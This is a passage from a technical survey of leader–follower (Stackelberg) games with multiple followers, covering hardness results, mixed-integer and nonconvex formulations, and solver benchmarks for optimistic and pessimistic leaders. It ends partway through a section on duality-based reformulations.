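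The argument so far gives the leader only one action, so it shows only that her payoff is hard to predict. Basilico and colleagues also show that choosing her strategy is hard. They give her a safe action, which pays every player 1/4, and a risky one, which makes the followers play the Conitzer–Sandholm game. The risky action pays her 0 if both followers choose f and 1 otherwise. Mixing the two actions multiplies the followers' payoffs by a positive number and adds a constant, so their equilibria don't change. The optimistic leader therefore always plays the risky action if the formula is satisfiable and never plays it if it isn't. Deciding whether she ever uses the safe action is thus NP-hard.

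Basilico and colleagues' result rules out an efficient test that identifies *every* unused leader action. A fast test may still find some of them, so their conclusion that one cannot shrink the search by discarding unused actions, as game theorists often do with dominated strategies, seems too strong.

The same game also shows why a leader's expected payoff can be hard to compute if she thinks the followers will pick an equilibrium at random. The game has one equilibrium for each satisfying assignment, plus the one at f. Suppose that all equilibria are equally likely and that the leader has only one action, which gives her 0 at f and 1 elsewhere. If there are S satisfying assignments, her expected payoff is S/(S + 1), so computing it exactly amounts to counting the assignments. Counting them is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

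The problem remains hard even if approximate equilibria are accepted. *Sum-of-Squares meets Nash* (2018) describes a reduction that turns a formula with N variables into a two-player game of size about $2^{\sqrt{N}}$. Finding an approximate equilibrium of this game with nearly the highest total payoff would show whether the formula is satisfiable. If deciding satisfiability takes exponential time, then a game of size G takes roughly $G^{\log G}$ steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. A leader who has only one action, and whose payoff is the sum of the followers' payoffs, faces exactly this problem.

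### Why pessimism is hard even with pure followers

When two followers play pure strategies, each linear program ensures that one pair of their actions is an equilibrium at the leader's strategy x. A pessimistic leader also has to know which other pairs are equilibria at x, and Coniglio and colleagues show that there can be exponentially many sets of other equilibria to consider.

In their game the leader has r actions, where r no longer denotes a probability. Each follower has the same r actions plus "out". With r = 2, the followers' expected payoffs are as follows, where 0 < b < c ≤ 1/r.

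| | 1 | 2 | out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | $x_1, x_1$ | b, b | 1, 0 |
| **2** | b, b | $x_2, x_2$ | 1, 0 |
| **out** | c, 0 | c, 0 | c, b |

Only cells in which both followers match the same leader action can be equilibria. If they choose different numbers, follower 1 prefers out, because c > b. If exactly one is out, follower 2 can gain b by switching, and if both are out, follower 1 can gain by choosing a number. At (i, i) each follower gets $x_i$, and follower 1 could get c by switching to out. So (i, i) is an equilibrium exactly when $x_i \ge c$.

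The leader can make any group of these cells the full set of equilibria by dividing her probability equally among the corresponding actions. At least one cell is always an equilibrium, because at least one $x_i$ is 1/r or more. This gives $2^r - 1$ possible sets of equilibria, which is 1,023 for ten actions and more than a billion for 30.

The reduction starts from Independent Set, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a graph has J vertices with no edge between any two of them. Each vertex becomes a leader action. When the followers play (i, i) and the leader plays j, she gets 0 if j = i, 1 if no edge joins i and j, and −1/c − 1 if an edge does. She gets 0 in every other outcome.

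In a graph with three vertices and a single edge, between 2 and 3, setting c = 0.05 makes the penalty −21. If the leader divides her probability equally between 1 and 2, the equilibria are (1, 1) and (2, 2), and each gives her ½. If she divides it equally between 2 and 3, she gets −10.5 at either equilibrium. In general, putting probability at least c on both ends of an edge gives her a negative payoff, which is worse than the 0 that any pure strategy guarantees. Dividing her probability equally over J unconnected vertices gives her 1 − 1/J at every equilibrium.

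She might also put a little less than c on other actions, which creates no new equilibria. Coniglio and colleagues choose c below $1/(r+1)^2$, so this gains her less than a larger independent set would. She can therefore get at least 1 − 1/J exactly when the graph has J vertices with no edges between them.

This proof doesn't rule out good approximations. Two unconnected vertices give the leader ½, and no graph gives her more than 1, so getting half the optimum is easy in these games. To rule out approximations, Coniglio and colleagues use a second reduction, from 3-SAT (satisfiability with three literals per clause) to games with three followers.

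The leader now has one action for each of the r variables and a spare action. Her strategy encodes an assignment in which a variable is true if its action has probability above 1/(r + 1) and false if it has less. The spare action takes the remaining probability, so she can encode all $2^r$ assignments. For every clause, each follower has eight actions, one for each way of setting the clause's three variables. The followers are in equilibrium only if all three choose the same action and its settings agree with the leader's assignment. Each follower's payoff enforces agreement on one of the three variables.

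The leader gets 1 if these settings make the clause true and ε if they make it false. Her assignment produces one equilibrium per clause, and in the pessimistic case the followers choose one where the clause is false, if one exists. The most she can guarantee is therefore 1 if the formula is satisfiable and ε otherwise. With ε below $2^{-r}$, no polynomial guarantee is possible. In the optimistic case, she would need only one true clause, which is easy to arrange.

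### Followers who do not affect one another

Some games avoid these difficulties because of their structure. De Nittis and colleagues study polymatrix games in which each follower's payoff depends only on his own action and the leader's. Such a game is equivalent to a Bayesian game in which the leader faces a single follower of uncertain type, with one type for each original follower. They prove that, for a fixed number of followers, both the optimistic and the pessimistic problem can be solved in polynomial time. The pessimistic case is easier than in general games because each follower plays a best response to x alone, so the leader can usually avoid an unfavourable tie by adjusting x slightly, as with one follower.

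If the number of followers is unlimited, both problems are Poly-APX-complete. The proof uses a game in which the leader's optimal payoff equals the size of the largest clique (a set of vertices that are all connected to one another) in a graph. With n followers, a simple algorithm still guarantees the leader at least 1/n of the optimum, provided that her payoffs are never negative. She solves the game against each follower separately and commits to the strategy from the most profitable of these games.

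In one of their examples, a guard protects an airport, a bank and a church from two gangs. She gains 9 for catching a gang at the airport, 5 at the bank and 7 at the church. A successful crime at these places is worth 8, 4 and 6 to gang 1 and 6, 8 and 4 to gang 2, and a caught gang gets 0. There are nine pairs of targets, so the optimistic problem can be solved with nine linear programs. The guard should visit the three places with probabilities 13/37, 19/37 and 5/37. Both gangs then choose the airport, and she expects about 6.3. The simple algorithm finds that she could expect 4.8 against gang 1 alone and 3.5 against gang 2 alone, so she commits to the strategy for gang 1. Gang 2 then robs the bank, where she sometimes catches it, and she expects about 5.2 in total. That is 83% of the optimum, compared with the 50% that the algorithm guarantees.

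For Bayesian games, *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) suggests another way to avoid the hardness. If the leader can learn to predict the follower's type from the context, she only has to solve the easy one-follower problem for that type. This doesn't work for several followers who are present at once, because there is no single type to predict.

### Congestion games

In congestion games, followers reach a pure equilibrium if they keep switching, one at a time, to a best response. In a *singleton* congestion game every player uses just one resource, at a cost that depends on the number of users. If k followers use resource i, each expects to pay

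$$x_i\, c_i(k+1) + (1 - x_i)\, c_i(k),$$

where $c_i(k)$ is the cost with k users, because the leader joins them with probability $x_i$.

When all followers have the same options, only the number of followers on each resource matters. A hundred followers choosing among three resources have $3^{100}$ combinations of actions, but these produce only 5,151 different sets of counts. The next table shows how much this helps an optimistic leader, who here wants to minimise her own cost. In the rows marked "never fall", adding a user never lowers a resource's cost.

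| Followers' options | Costs | Pure leader | Mixed leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One resource, same options for all | never fall | polynomial | polynomial |
| One resource, same options for all | may fall | polynomial | not in Poly-APX |
| One resource, four classes of followers | never fall | polynomial | NP-hard |
| One resource, options differ freely | never fall | not in Poly-APX | not in Poly-APX |
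| Two resources, same options for all | never fall | not in Poly-APX | not in Poly-APX |

Castiglioni and colleagues prove the results for followers with identical options and for followers whose options differ freely. These results also hold for a pessimistic leader. In *Leadership in Congestion Games*, Marchesi, Castiglioni and Gatti (2019) add results for classes of followers, such as ordinary and priority users, and for actions that use two resources. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of classes when the leader plays a pure strategy.

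The first row is easy because mixing cannot lower the leader's cost, so she can try the resources one at a time. When costs may fall, mixing can help, but the right probabilities are hard to find. In the proof, she achieves a low cost only by playing certain resources with probabilities proportional to whole numbers from a list. These probabilities add up to 1 only if the chosen numbers sum to half the list's total, and deciding whether such a choice exists is NP-complete.

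The easy cases cover only users who each pick one resource, such as a server or a car park. They don't cover most drivers, because a route usually consists of several road segments and the guarantee is lost with as few as two.

### Continuous decisions

If the followers choose quantities or prices, their actions can't be listed, so the results above don't apply directly. With convex costs, their equilibria are the solutions of a variational inequality, which requires that no feasible move from the current point lowers any player's cost to first order. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (Kapron and Samieefar, 2024) proves that finding an approximate solution is PPAD-complete in general. Predicting the followers can therefore be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a finite game.

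A common assumption is that the followers' game is strongly monotone, which roughly means that each follower's cost curves upwards strongly enough to outweigh the others' influence on him. The followers' equilibrium is then unique, so the optimistic and pessimistic cases coincide, but the leader's problem may still have many local optima. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) assumes strong monotonicity and so aims for a stationary point, which need not be the leader's best commitment. At such a point, the gradient of her objective is nearly zero and each follower is close to a best response.

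### Instances of practical size

A hardness proof is about how the worst instances of a class scale, so it gives little information about any particular game. For a formula with N variables and M clauses, the Conitzer–Sandholm game gives each follower 3N + M + 1 actions. With ten actions per follower, the game can encode a formula with two variables and three clauses, which is easy to solve by hand. Encoding 50 variables and 200 clauses takes 351 actions, and modern satisfiability solvers can usually decide formulas of that size quickly.

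Real payoffs also rarely resemble those in the inapproximability proofs, which depend on some outcomes being exponentially worse than others. If all the leader's payoffs lie between 1 and 10, any commitment gives her at least a tenth of the optimum. Finding the exact optimum may still be hard, but Conitzer and Sandholm note that algorithms which guess the actions played in equilibrium are often quite fast, even though they need exponentially many guesses on some games.

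A polynomial bound can make an instance look easier than it is, because the bound may hold only for a fixed number of followers. De Nittis and colleagues tested their pessimistic algorithm on random games in which the followers do not affect one another. Within two hours it could handle up to 65 actions per player with two followers, but only four with nine followers. These limits correspond to 4,225 and 262,144 combinations of follower actions. For methods that go through these combinations, their number, $m^n$ for $n$ followers with $m$ actions each, is a better guide to the running time than the fact that the bound is polynomial.

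An exact solver is still worth trying on a game that belongs to a hard class. But no method can be fast on every instance, so a good choice is a solver that gives a bound on the optimum if it runs out of time.

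## Solving the optimistic case for finite games

An optimistic leader can choose the followers' strategies along with her own, as long as the followers' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The difficulty is writing this condition in a form that a solver can handle. Linear constraints are enough if the followers play pure strategies. If they can mix, the constraints contain products of unknown probabilities, and a solver may finish in a second or fail to finish within an hour, depending on how the constraints are written.

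### Followers who play pure strategies

Take one pair of actions, j* for follower 1 and k* for follower 2. The pair is an equilibrium at x if neither follower gains by switching alone, and with the actions fixed, each of these comparisons is linear in x. Coniglio and colleagues therefore solve one linear program for each pair:

$$\max_x \; \sum_i U^{ij^*k^*} x_i$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \big(U_1^{ij^*k^*} - U_1^{ijk^*}\big)\, x_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } j,$$

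$$\sum_i \big(U_2^{ij^*k^*} - U_2^{ij^*k}\big)\, x_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1, \quad x_i \ge 0.$$

As with a single follower, some of the programs may be infeasible, and the leader keeps the best solution among the rest.

In the game with tables I and II, the leader's only unknown is r, the probability of playing II. The four programs are small enough to solve by hand:

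| Pair | Follower 1 stays if | Follower 2 stays if | Feasible r | Leader's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (T, L) | 1 − r ≥ ½ | 1 − r ≥ 2 | none | – |
| (T, R) | 2 ≥ 1 − r | 2 ≥ 1 − r | 0 to 1 | 10, at r = 1 |
| (B, L) | ½ ≥ 1 − r | ½ ≥ 1 − r | ½ to 1 | 1, at any feasible r |
| (B, R) | 1 − r ≥ 2 | 1 − r ≥ ½ | none | – |

Only two pairs are feasible, and the leader commits to II and expects 10.

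With two followers and ten actions per player, there are 100 programs, each with ten variables and 18 comparisons, but the leader can often skip most of the programs. If the followers play (j, k), her payoff is at most the largest entry $U^{ijk}$ over her own actions i. She can solve the programs in decreasing order of this bound and stop once the best payoff she has found is at least the bound for the next pair. In the example, she would start with (T, R), get 10, and stop, because her payoff at any other pair is at most 1.

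### Bounds to compute before the followers mix

A pure equilibrium remains an equilibrium when the followers are allowed to mix, so the enumeration also gives a lower bound on the optimistic value with mixed followers, and a commitment that achieves it. For an upper bound, the leader can use the largest payoff in her table or, usually better, the value of the linear program for correlated commitments. If the two bounds are equal, she has solved the mixed problem using only linear programs. The bounds are equal for tables I and II, where no entry exceeds 10.

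In the heads-or-tails game from the opening section, the leader gets 1 whenever follower 2 plays tails and loses 0.16 whenever she plays A. All four programs are infeasible for this game, so they give no lower bound. The linear program for correlated commitments gives 0.64. The leader achieves this by recommending heads to both followers with probability 1/6, tails to both with probability 1/3, heads to follower 1 and tails to follower 2 with probability 1/3, and the reverse with probability 1/6. She plays A only when she recommends heads to both. If the followers randomise independently, the most she can get is 0.52. Computing that maximum requires constraints that describe mixed equilibria.

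### One problem instead of two levels

Basilico and colleagues obtain these constraints from the followers' own optimisation problems. Write $e_{1j}$ for what follower 1 expects from action j, and $e_{2k}$ for what follower 2 expects from action k:

$$e_{1j} = \sum_{i,k} U_1^{ijk}\, x_i\, y_{2k}, \qquad e_{2k} = \sum_{i,j} U_2^{ijk}\, x_i\, y_{1j}.$$

Once x and $y_2$ are fixed, the values $e_{1j}$ are just numbers, and follower 1 maximises $\sum_j e_{1j}\, y_{1j}$ over his own probabilities. This is a linear program. By complementary slackness, a standard optimality condition for linear programs, $y_1$ is optimal exactly when there is a number $v_1$ with

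$$v_1 \ge e_{1j} \quad \text{and} \quad y_{1j}\,(v_1 - e_{1j}) = 0 \quad \text{for every } j.$$

The number $v_1$ is follower 1's best-response value, the most he can expect from any action. The difference $v_1 - e_{1j}$ is his regret from playing j. The equality is a complementarity constraint: the probability of an action and its regret cannot both be positive, so he plays only actions that earn him $v_1$. Follower 2's conditions have the same form, and y is a Nash equilibrium at x when both sets hold at once. The leader's problem is then

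$$\max_{x,\,y,\,v} \; \sum_{i,j,k} U^{ijk}\, x_i\, y_{1j}\, y_{2k}$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad v_1 \ge e_{1j}, \quad y_{1j}\,(v_1 - e_{1j}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } j,$$

$$v_2 \ge e_{2k}, \quad y_{2k}\,(v_2 - e_{2k}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } k,$$

where x, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are probability distributions. This is a single-level reformulation, because the followers no longer appear as separate optimisers.

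At the optimum of the heads-or-tails game, the leader plays A with probability ½. Follower 1 then plays heads with probability 0.5 and follower 2 with probability 0.4. Follower 1 gets 1.5 · 0.4 = 0.6 from heads and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 from tails, so $v_1 = 0.6$ and both regrets are zero. Follower 2 gets 0.5 from either action, so $v_2 = 0.5$.

Basilico and colleagues require $v_1$ and $v_2$ to be nonnegative. This is harmless in their tests, where all payoffs lie between 0 and 100, but it would exclude equilibria in a game with negative payoffs. A modeller who applies the formulation to such a game should let both values take either sign.

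If every player has m actions, this *complementarity formulation* has a cubic objective, 2m cubic constraints and 2m quadratic ones. The inequality $v_1 \ge e_{1j}$ is quadratic because $e_{1j}$ multiplies x by $y_2$, and the equality is cubic because it also multiplies $e_{1j}$ by $y_{1j}$. Since every product $y_{1j}(v_1 - e_{1j})$ is nonnegative, it is enough to require that their sum be zero, which leaves one cubic constraint per follower but removes none of the cubic terms.

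### Replacing the complementarity constraints with binary variables

An action has either zero probability or zero regret, and a binary variable can record which. Let $s_{1j} = 1$ mean that follower 1 does not play j, and $s_{1j} = 0$ mean that j has no regret. The constraints

$$y_{1j} \le 1 - s_{1j}, \qquad v_1 - e_{1j} \le M_1\, s_{1j}$$

then do the work of the complementarity constraint. When $s_{1j} = 1$, the left constraint forces the probability to zero and the right one allows any regret up to the big-M constant $M_1$. When $s_{1j} = 0$, the probability is free and the regret must be zero. Follower 2 gets the same pair of constraints with his own variables and constant.

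$M_1$ has to be at least as large as any regret that can occur, or the model will exclude some equilibria. Basilico and colleagues use an upper bound on the followers' payoffs, which again relies on the payoffs being nonnegative. Their earlier *Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers* gives a safer rule, which uses the difference between each follower's largest and smallest payoffs. With tables I and II, this difference is 2 for both followers.

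An unnecessarily large constant weakens the relaxation that solvers start from. This relaxation lets the binary variables take fractional values, so a follower can play an action that has positive regret. With $M_1 = 2$, setting $s_{1j} = 0.1$ allows follower 1 to play an action with probability 0.9 only if its regret is at most 0.2. With $M_1 = 1{,}000$, setting $s_{1j} = 0.002$ allows a probability of 0.998 and a regret of 2, the largest possible in that game. The relaxed constraints then barely enforce the equilibrium condition, and the solver must enforce it by fixing the binary variables one after another.

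This *binary formulation* has no cubic constraints, but its objective is still cubic. It has 4m quadratic constraints, since each $e_{1j}$ and $e_{2k}$ appears in two of them. Introducing a separate variable for each expected payoff, as the earlier paper does, reduces the number of quadratic constraints to 2m.

### Giving the products their own variables

Global solvers such as BARON and SCIP handle the remaining products by spatial branch and bound. They replace each product w = uv of two probabilities with linear limits known as a McCormick envelope:

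$$\max(0,\; u + v - 1) \;\le\; w \;\le\; \min(u, v).$$

The relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its value is an upper bound on the leader's payoff, but its solution may violate w = uv. At u = v = 0.5, for example, w can be anything from 0 to 0.5, although the true product is 0.25. The solver then splits the range of a variable and computes a tighter envelope on each part. If it splits u at 0.5, both envelopes force w to be exactly 0.25 at that point. The solver discards a part if its upper bound is no higher than the value of the best solution found so far, and otherwise splits it further. When the overall upper bound meets that value, the best solution is a global optimum up to the solver's tolerance. If time runs out first, the gap between the overall upper bound and the best value found limits how much more the leader could gain.

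Basilico and colleagues carry out the substitution themselves before calling the solver. They introduce

$$a_{ij} = x_i\, y_{1j}, \qquad b_{ik} = x_i\, y_{2k}, \qquad p_{ijk} = a_{ij}\, y_{2k},$$

and write the objective and the expected payoffs in terms of these variables. Everything except the definitions themselves becomes linear: the leader maximises $\sum U^{ijk} p_{ijk}$, follower 1's expected payoffs use only b, and follower 2's use only a. There are now $m^3 + 2m^2$ quadratic constraints, which is 1,200 for ten actions per player, but each contains just one product of two variables.

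A solver could make this substitution on its own. The advantage of doing it by hand is that one can add facts about the new variables. The numbers $a_{ij}$ are the joint probabilities of the leader's and follower 1's actions, so they must add up to one, and the same is true of the $b_{ik}$ and the $p_{ijk}$:

$$\sum_{i,j} a_{ij} = 1, \qquad \sum_{i,k} b_{ik} = 1, \qquad \sum_{i,j,k} p_{ijk} = 1.$$

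These equations are redundant when the products are exact, but they shrink the relaxation. Suppose that the leader and follower 1 each have two actions and play them with equal probability. Each of the four products should then be 0.25. The envelopes alone would allow all four to be 0.5, but the sum-to-one constraint rules this out because the total would be 2.

Zhang, An and Subrahmanian (2023), in *Computing Optimal Nash Equilibria in Multiplayer Games*, point out that a total of one is not much of a restriction. The values 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 satisfy it and are still wrong. They add the constraints that any joint distribution must satisfy:

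$$\sum_j a_{ij} = x_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i a_{ij} = y_{1j} \ \text{ for every } j.$$

The first follows from multiplying $\sum_j y_{1j} = 1$ by $x_i$. The values 0.2 and 0.2 now fail because they add up to 0.4 instead of 0.5. Zhang and her co-authors prove that such constraints strictly tighten the relaxation without excluding any equilibrium. They look for the best equilibrium of a game without a leader, which is the leader's problem when she has only one action. The constraints also hold when she has many.

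These constraints still allow some wrong values. For example, the products 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5 have the right row and column sums, but they describe two players who always coordinate. The solver has to branch to rule out this kind of correlation.

### Why polymatrix games are easier

In a polymatrix game, let $A_1^{ij}$ be the part of follower 1's payoff that comes from his game with the leader, and $B_1^{jk}$ the part from his game with follower 2. His expected payoff from action j is then

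$$e_{1j} = \sum_i A_1^{ij}\, x_i + \sum_k B_1^{jk}\, y_{2k}.$$

The expression has no product of x and $y_2$, so it is linear, and the degree of every formulation drops by one. The leader's payoff still contains products of her probabilities with each follower's, but no term multiplies her probabilities by both followers' at once.

| Formulation | Normal form | Polymatrix |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | cubic objective, 2m cubic and 2m quadratic constraints | quadratic objective, 2m quadratic constraints |
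| Binary | cubic objective, 4m quadratic constraints | quadratic objective, linear constraints |
| Product | linear objective, $m^3 + 2m^2$ quadratic constraints | linear objective, $2m^2$ quadratic constraints |

The difference in size between the normal-form and polymatrix versions grows with the number of followers. With five followers and ten actions per player, the product formulation needs a million joint probabilities in normal form. The polymatrix version needs 500 products, 100 for each follower.

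The polymatrix complementarity constraint for follower 1 is

$$y_{1j}\Big(v_1 - \sum_i A_1^{ij}\, x_i - \sum_k B_1^{jk}\, y_{2k}\Big) = 0.$$

*Bilevel programming methods for computing single-leader-multi-follower equilibria* has a plus sign before the second sum, both here and in the corresponding big-M constraint. Both sums should be subtracted, as in the earlier paper by Basilico and colleagues. Suppose that follower 1's best action earns him 3 from the leader's part and 2 from follower 2's part, so that $v_1 = 5$. The correct bracket is 5 − 3 − 2 = 0, so he may play the action. The misprinted bracket is 5 − 3 + 2 = 4, so he may not. If all the payoffs in a game are positive, the misprinted model has no feasible solution. The paper's experiments produced solutions, so the code presumably had the right signs.

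### A leader who can only play pure strategies

If the followers can see which action the leader takes, she gains nothing by mixing. She then has only m commitments to compare, and could find the followers' equilibrium that is best for her under each one. Each of these problems is still hard when the followers mix, so an algorithm should solve as few of them as possible.

Basilico and colleagues use an upper bound to skip some of the leader's actions. For each action i, they solve a linear program to find the correlated equilibrium of the followers' game that maximizes the leader's payoff. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so no Nash equilibrium at i can give her a higher payoff. The algorithm sorts the actions by this bound, from highest to lowest, and computes the leader's best Nash equilibrium for each in turn. It stops when the next bound is no higher than the best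 Nash equilibrium payoff found so far, because none of the remaining actions can do better.

The bounds for tables I and II are 5 and 10. The algorithm starts with II and finds the equilibrium (T, R), which is worth exactly 10, so it does not need to solve I.

Another method keeps the product formulation and requires each $x_i$ to be 0 or 1. The envelope for $a_{ij} = x_i y_{1j}$ is then exact, because it forces $a_{ij}$ to be 0 when $x_i = 0$ and $y_{1j}$ when $x_i = 1$. For a polymatrix game, this leaves a mixed-integer linear program. In the tests by Basilico and colleagues, skipping actions was far more effective. The next table gives the largest number of actions per player at which each method solved two-follower games within an hour.

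| | Normal form | Polymatrix |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed leader, product formulation | 9 | 15 |
| Pure leader, product formulation | 13 | 25 |
| Pure leader, skipping actions | 20 | 50 |

A leader who could mix but limits herself to pure strategies to save computing time gives up some payoff. In Conitzer's two-by-two game, she would get 2 instead of 2.5. The pure solution is still a useful starting point for solving the mixed problem, since it is feasible there.

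### What the solvers managed

For their main tests, Basilico and colleagues used GAMUT, a program that generates games for testing algorithms, to draw ten games of each size with random payoffs between 0 and 100. They allowed one hour per game on a single thread of a 2.33 GHz machine with 8 GB of memory. The earlier version of the study lists the solvers SCIP 3.0.0, BARON 13.0.1 and CPLEX 12.6.2, all released in the first half of the 2010s. Current software and hardware should therefore be able to solve games at least as large as those reported.

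The best formulation depended on the solver. BARON did best with the complementarity formulation, which has only continuous variables, and solved games with up to eight actions per player. SCIP did best with the product formulation and solved games with up to nine, but at most three with either of the other two formulations. With these best formulations, SCIP was also faster than BARON at every size. On eight families of structured games with eight actions per player, SCIP solved about 92% of the games and BARON about 81%, although SCIP had more trouble with one family, dispersion games.

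Each added follower was expensive. These are SCIP's average times in seconds with the product formulation, where a dash means that the study gives no time:

| Followers | Normal form, 4 actions | Normal form, 5 actions | Polymatrix, 5 actions | Polymatrix, 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 24 | 0.2 | 195 |
| 3 | 143 | 1,304 | 5 | 1,948 |
| 4 | 2,017 | – | 8 | 2,175 |

For games too large to solve, Basilico and colleagues report the optimality gap, which is the solver's upper bound minus the best payoff found, as a percentage of that payoff. With two followers, SCIP's average gap stayed below 15% in both normal-form and polymatrix games with up to 25 actions. BARON often found no equilibrium in normal-form games with 20 or more actions. They remark that an almost constant gap is surprising for such a hard problem.

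A second set of tests makes it less surprising. Basilico, Coniglio and colleagues (2017), in *Bilevel programming approaches to the computation of … equilibria*, ran the three formulations in SCIP 3.2.1 on games with 4 to 45 actions, and they list the two bounds separately:

| Formulation | Average gap | Games with a solution | Average upper bound | Average best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | 94.3% | 7% | 100 | 5.7 |
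| Binary | 74.6% | 37% | 100 | 25.4 |
| Product | 12.7% | 97% | 98.5 | 85.9 |

Here the gap is a percentage of the upper bound. No payoff in these games exceeds 100, so an upper bound of 100 is trivial. With 25 actions, even the product formulation had an average upper bound of 100.0 after an hour, and its best solutions averaged 84.3. The gap is a valid guarantee, but the solver did almost nothing to rule out better commitments, so any other method that found a payoff of 84 could offer the same guarantee. In a game where the leader's largest payoff is far above what any commitment can achieve, the same solver could report a much larger gap for an optimal commitment.

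Local optimisation was fast but found poor solutions. The solver SNOPT, restarted from 30 random points on the complementarity formulation, returned solutions with a median value of only 10% to 20% of the optimum in games with up to seven actions. Complementarity constraints are hard for a local method because the feasible points lie on many separate pieces, one for each choice of which actions to play, and a small step rarely leads from one piece to a better one.

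### Newer tests with current solvers

In more recent experiments on a narrower task, finding any one Nash equilibrium of a game without a leader, continuous formulations did better than binary ones. In *Multilinear formulations for computing a Nash equilibrium of multi-player games*, Fischer and Gupte (2022) maximised the sum over all players of actual payoff minus best-response value. This sum is never positive, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. The solver soon reached zero but spent a long time proving that nothing higher was possible. Since this was already known, they replaced the objective with a constraint that the sum be at least zero. The new version found equilibria faster than the methods they tried from Gambit, a standard software library for game theory, while their mixed-integer versions brought no improvement.

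Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025), in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, used Gurobi 12.0 and KNITRO 14.2 on a 16-core Intel i9-12900. They keep the complementarity constraints but minimise the largest violation t:

$$\min \; t \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad t \ge y_{fj}\,(v_f - e_{fj}), \quad v_f \ge e_{fj} \quad \text{for every player } f \text{ and action } j.$$

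The minimum of t is always zero, because every finite game has an equilibrium. KNITRO, a local solver with special support for complementarity constraints, first finds a point where t is small. Gurobi starts its global search from that point and can discard every region in which t must be larger. If the search stops early, no player can gain more by deviating than t times the largest number of actions any player has. With t = 0.0001 and at most six actions per player, this bound is 0.0006 for payoffs scaled to between 0 and 1.

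They tested 96 games in which each player's payoff depends on neighbours in a graph. Solving the binary formulation directly with Gurobi ran out of time after an hour on 77 of them, and the method by Zhang and colleagues did so on 76. The new method solved all 96. So local search can be useful even though SNOPT did badly on its own, provided that a global solver continues from the point it finds.

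The success doesn't carry over directly to the leader's problem. Both of the newer methods are fast partly because the optimal value is known in advance, so they can stop when they reach it. A leader who wants the best equilibrium doesn't know her optimal value. She could adapt the idea by adding the constraint $u(x, y) \ge K$, making x a variable, and checking whether t can still be zero. With payoffs between 0 and 100, ten such checks with suitably chosen values of K would locate her optimal value to within about 0.1. But whenever K is too high, the solver has to prove that no equilibrium achieves it, and proof was also the slow part of Fischer and Gupte's experiments.

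Černý and colleagues also warn against relying on random games. In five GAMUT families with up to six players and six actions, they searched only the pure profiles, which took at most two seconds per game. Only the random graphical games consistently required mixing. Two of the four easy families, covariant games and bidirectional local-effect games, are also among the eight structured families used to test the leader's problem. On games like these, enumerating the pure equilibria may give the leader most of the payoff that a nonconvex solver would find. A solver can then start from that solution. BARON and SCIP performed better with different formulations, so it is worth trying both the complementarity and the product version before giving up on an exact answer.

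## Solving the pessimistic case for finite games

A pessimistic leader wants a payoff v that she gets at every equilibrium the followers might play. In the optimistic formulations the solver chooses x and y together, so the constraints only have to make y an equilibrium. The pessimistic problem needs one constraint for each equilibrium:

$$\sup_{x,\,v}\; v \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad v \le u(x, y) \ \text{ for every } y \in E(x).$$

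The set E(x) of follower equilibria changes with the leader's strategy x, so the constraints depend on a variable that is still being optimised. Adding the followers' strategies y as variables doesn't help, because maximising the leader's payoff over both x and y would select the best equilibrium for the leader instead of the worst.

With a single follower, the pessimistic case adds only a small complication. Von Stengel and Zamir use one linear program to test whether an action is a best response on a full-dimensional region of the leader's strategies, and a second to find her best payoff in that region. With several followers, an equilibrium that is bad for the leader may be strict, in which case no small change in her strategy removes it.

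### Followers who can mix

Basilico and colleagues state that the pessimistic problem has no single-level reformulation of polynomial size when the followers can play mixed strategies. Their hardness construction suggests why. In its pessimistic version, the worst equilibrium for the leader is good for the leader exactly when a formula is unsatisfiable, so a reformulation whose constraints and solutions both have polynomial size would imply that NP = co-NP. Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, in *Computing a Pessimistic Stackelberg Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (2020), conjecture that the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard. That class contains questions of the form "is there an x that works against every y?", and most researchers believe it is larger than NP.

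The task is more manageable for a fixed x. The leader can take the equilibrium constraints from the optimistic case, treat x as a constant and minimise her payoff over y. With two followers, the expected payoffs $e_{1j}$ and $e_{2k}$ are then linear in the remaining unknowns, so the binary formulation has only linear constraints and a quadratic objective.

Basilico and colleagues build a heuristic on this. An outer search picks a commitment x, a spatial branch-and-bound solver finds the worst equilibrium at x, and the resulting payoff guides the choice of the next x. The outer search uses RBFOpt, a program for functions that can be evaluated but not written down. RBFOpt fits a smooth surface through the values found so far and searches that surface for promising points.

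However, the leader's worst payoff is not smooth. Suppose the followers can mix in the game with tables I and II, and the search first tries r = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The inner solver returns 5, 6.25, 1, about 0.90 and 1. These values show that the payoff falls somewhere between 0.25 and 0.5, but not that it first climbs almost to 7.5. The search could keep halving this interval, which gives 6.875 at r = 0.375 and about 7.19 at r = 0.4375. With ten leader actions, the payoff can drop along surfaces in a nine-dimensional space, and finding the best point next to one of them may take many evaluations, each of which is itself a hard problem.

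If the inner solver stops early, it may not have found the worst equilibrium, so the leader's payoff at the worst one found may overstate the guarantee. The solver's lower bound on the minimum is safe to use instead. The outer search gives no upper bound on the best possible guarantee, so the leader needs one from elsewhere, such as the linear program for correlated commitments.

### Pure followers: a reformulation by duality

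If the followers play only pure strategies, the worst equilibrium at a given x is the solution of a linear program, and linear programs have duals. Coniglio and his co-authors use this to remove the inner minimisation. For two followers, write $u^{jk}$ for the leader's expected payoff when they play j and k. Write $g_1^{jk}(j')$ for what follower 1 would gain by switching from j to j', and $g_2^{jk}(k')$ for what follower 2 would gain by switching from k to k':

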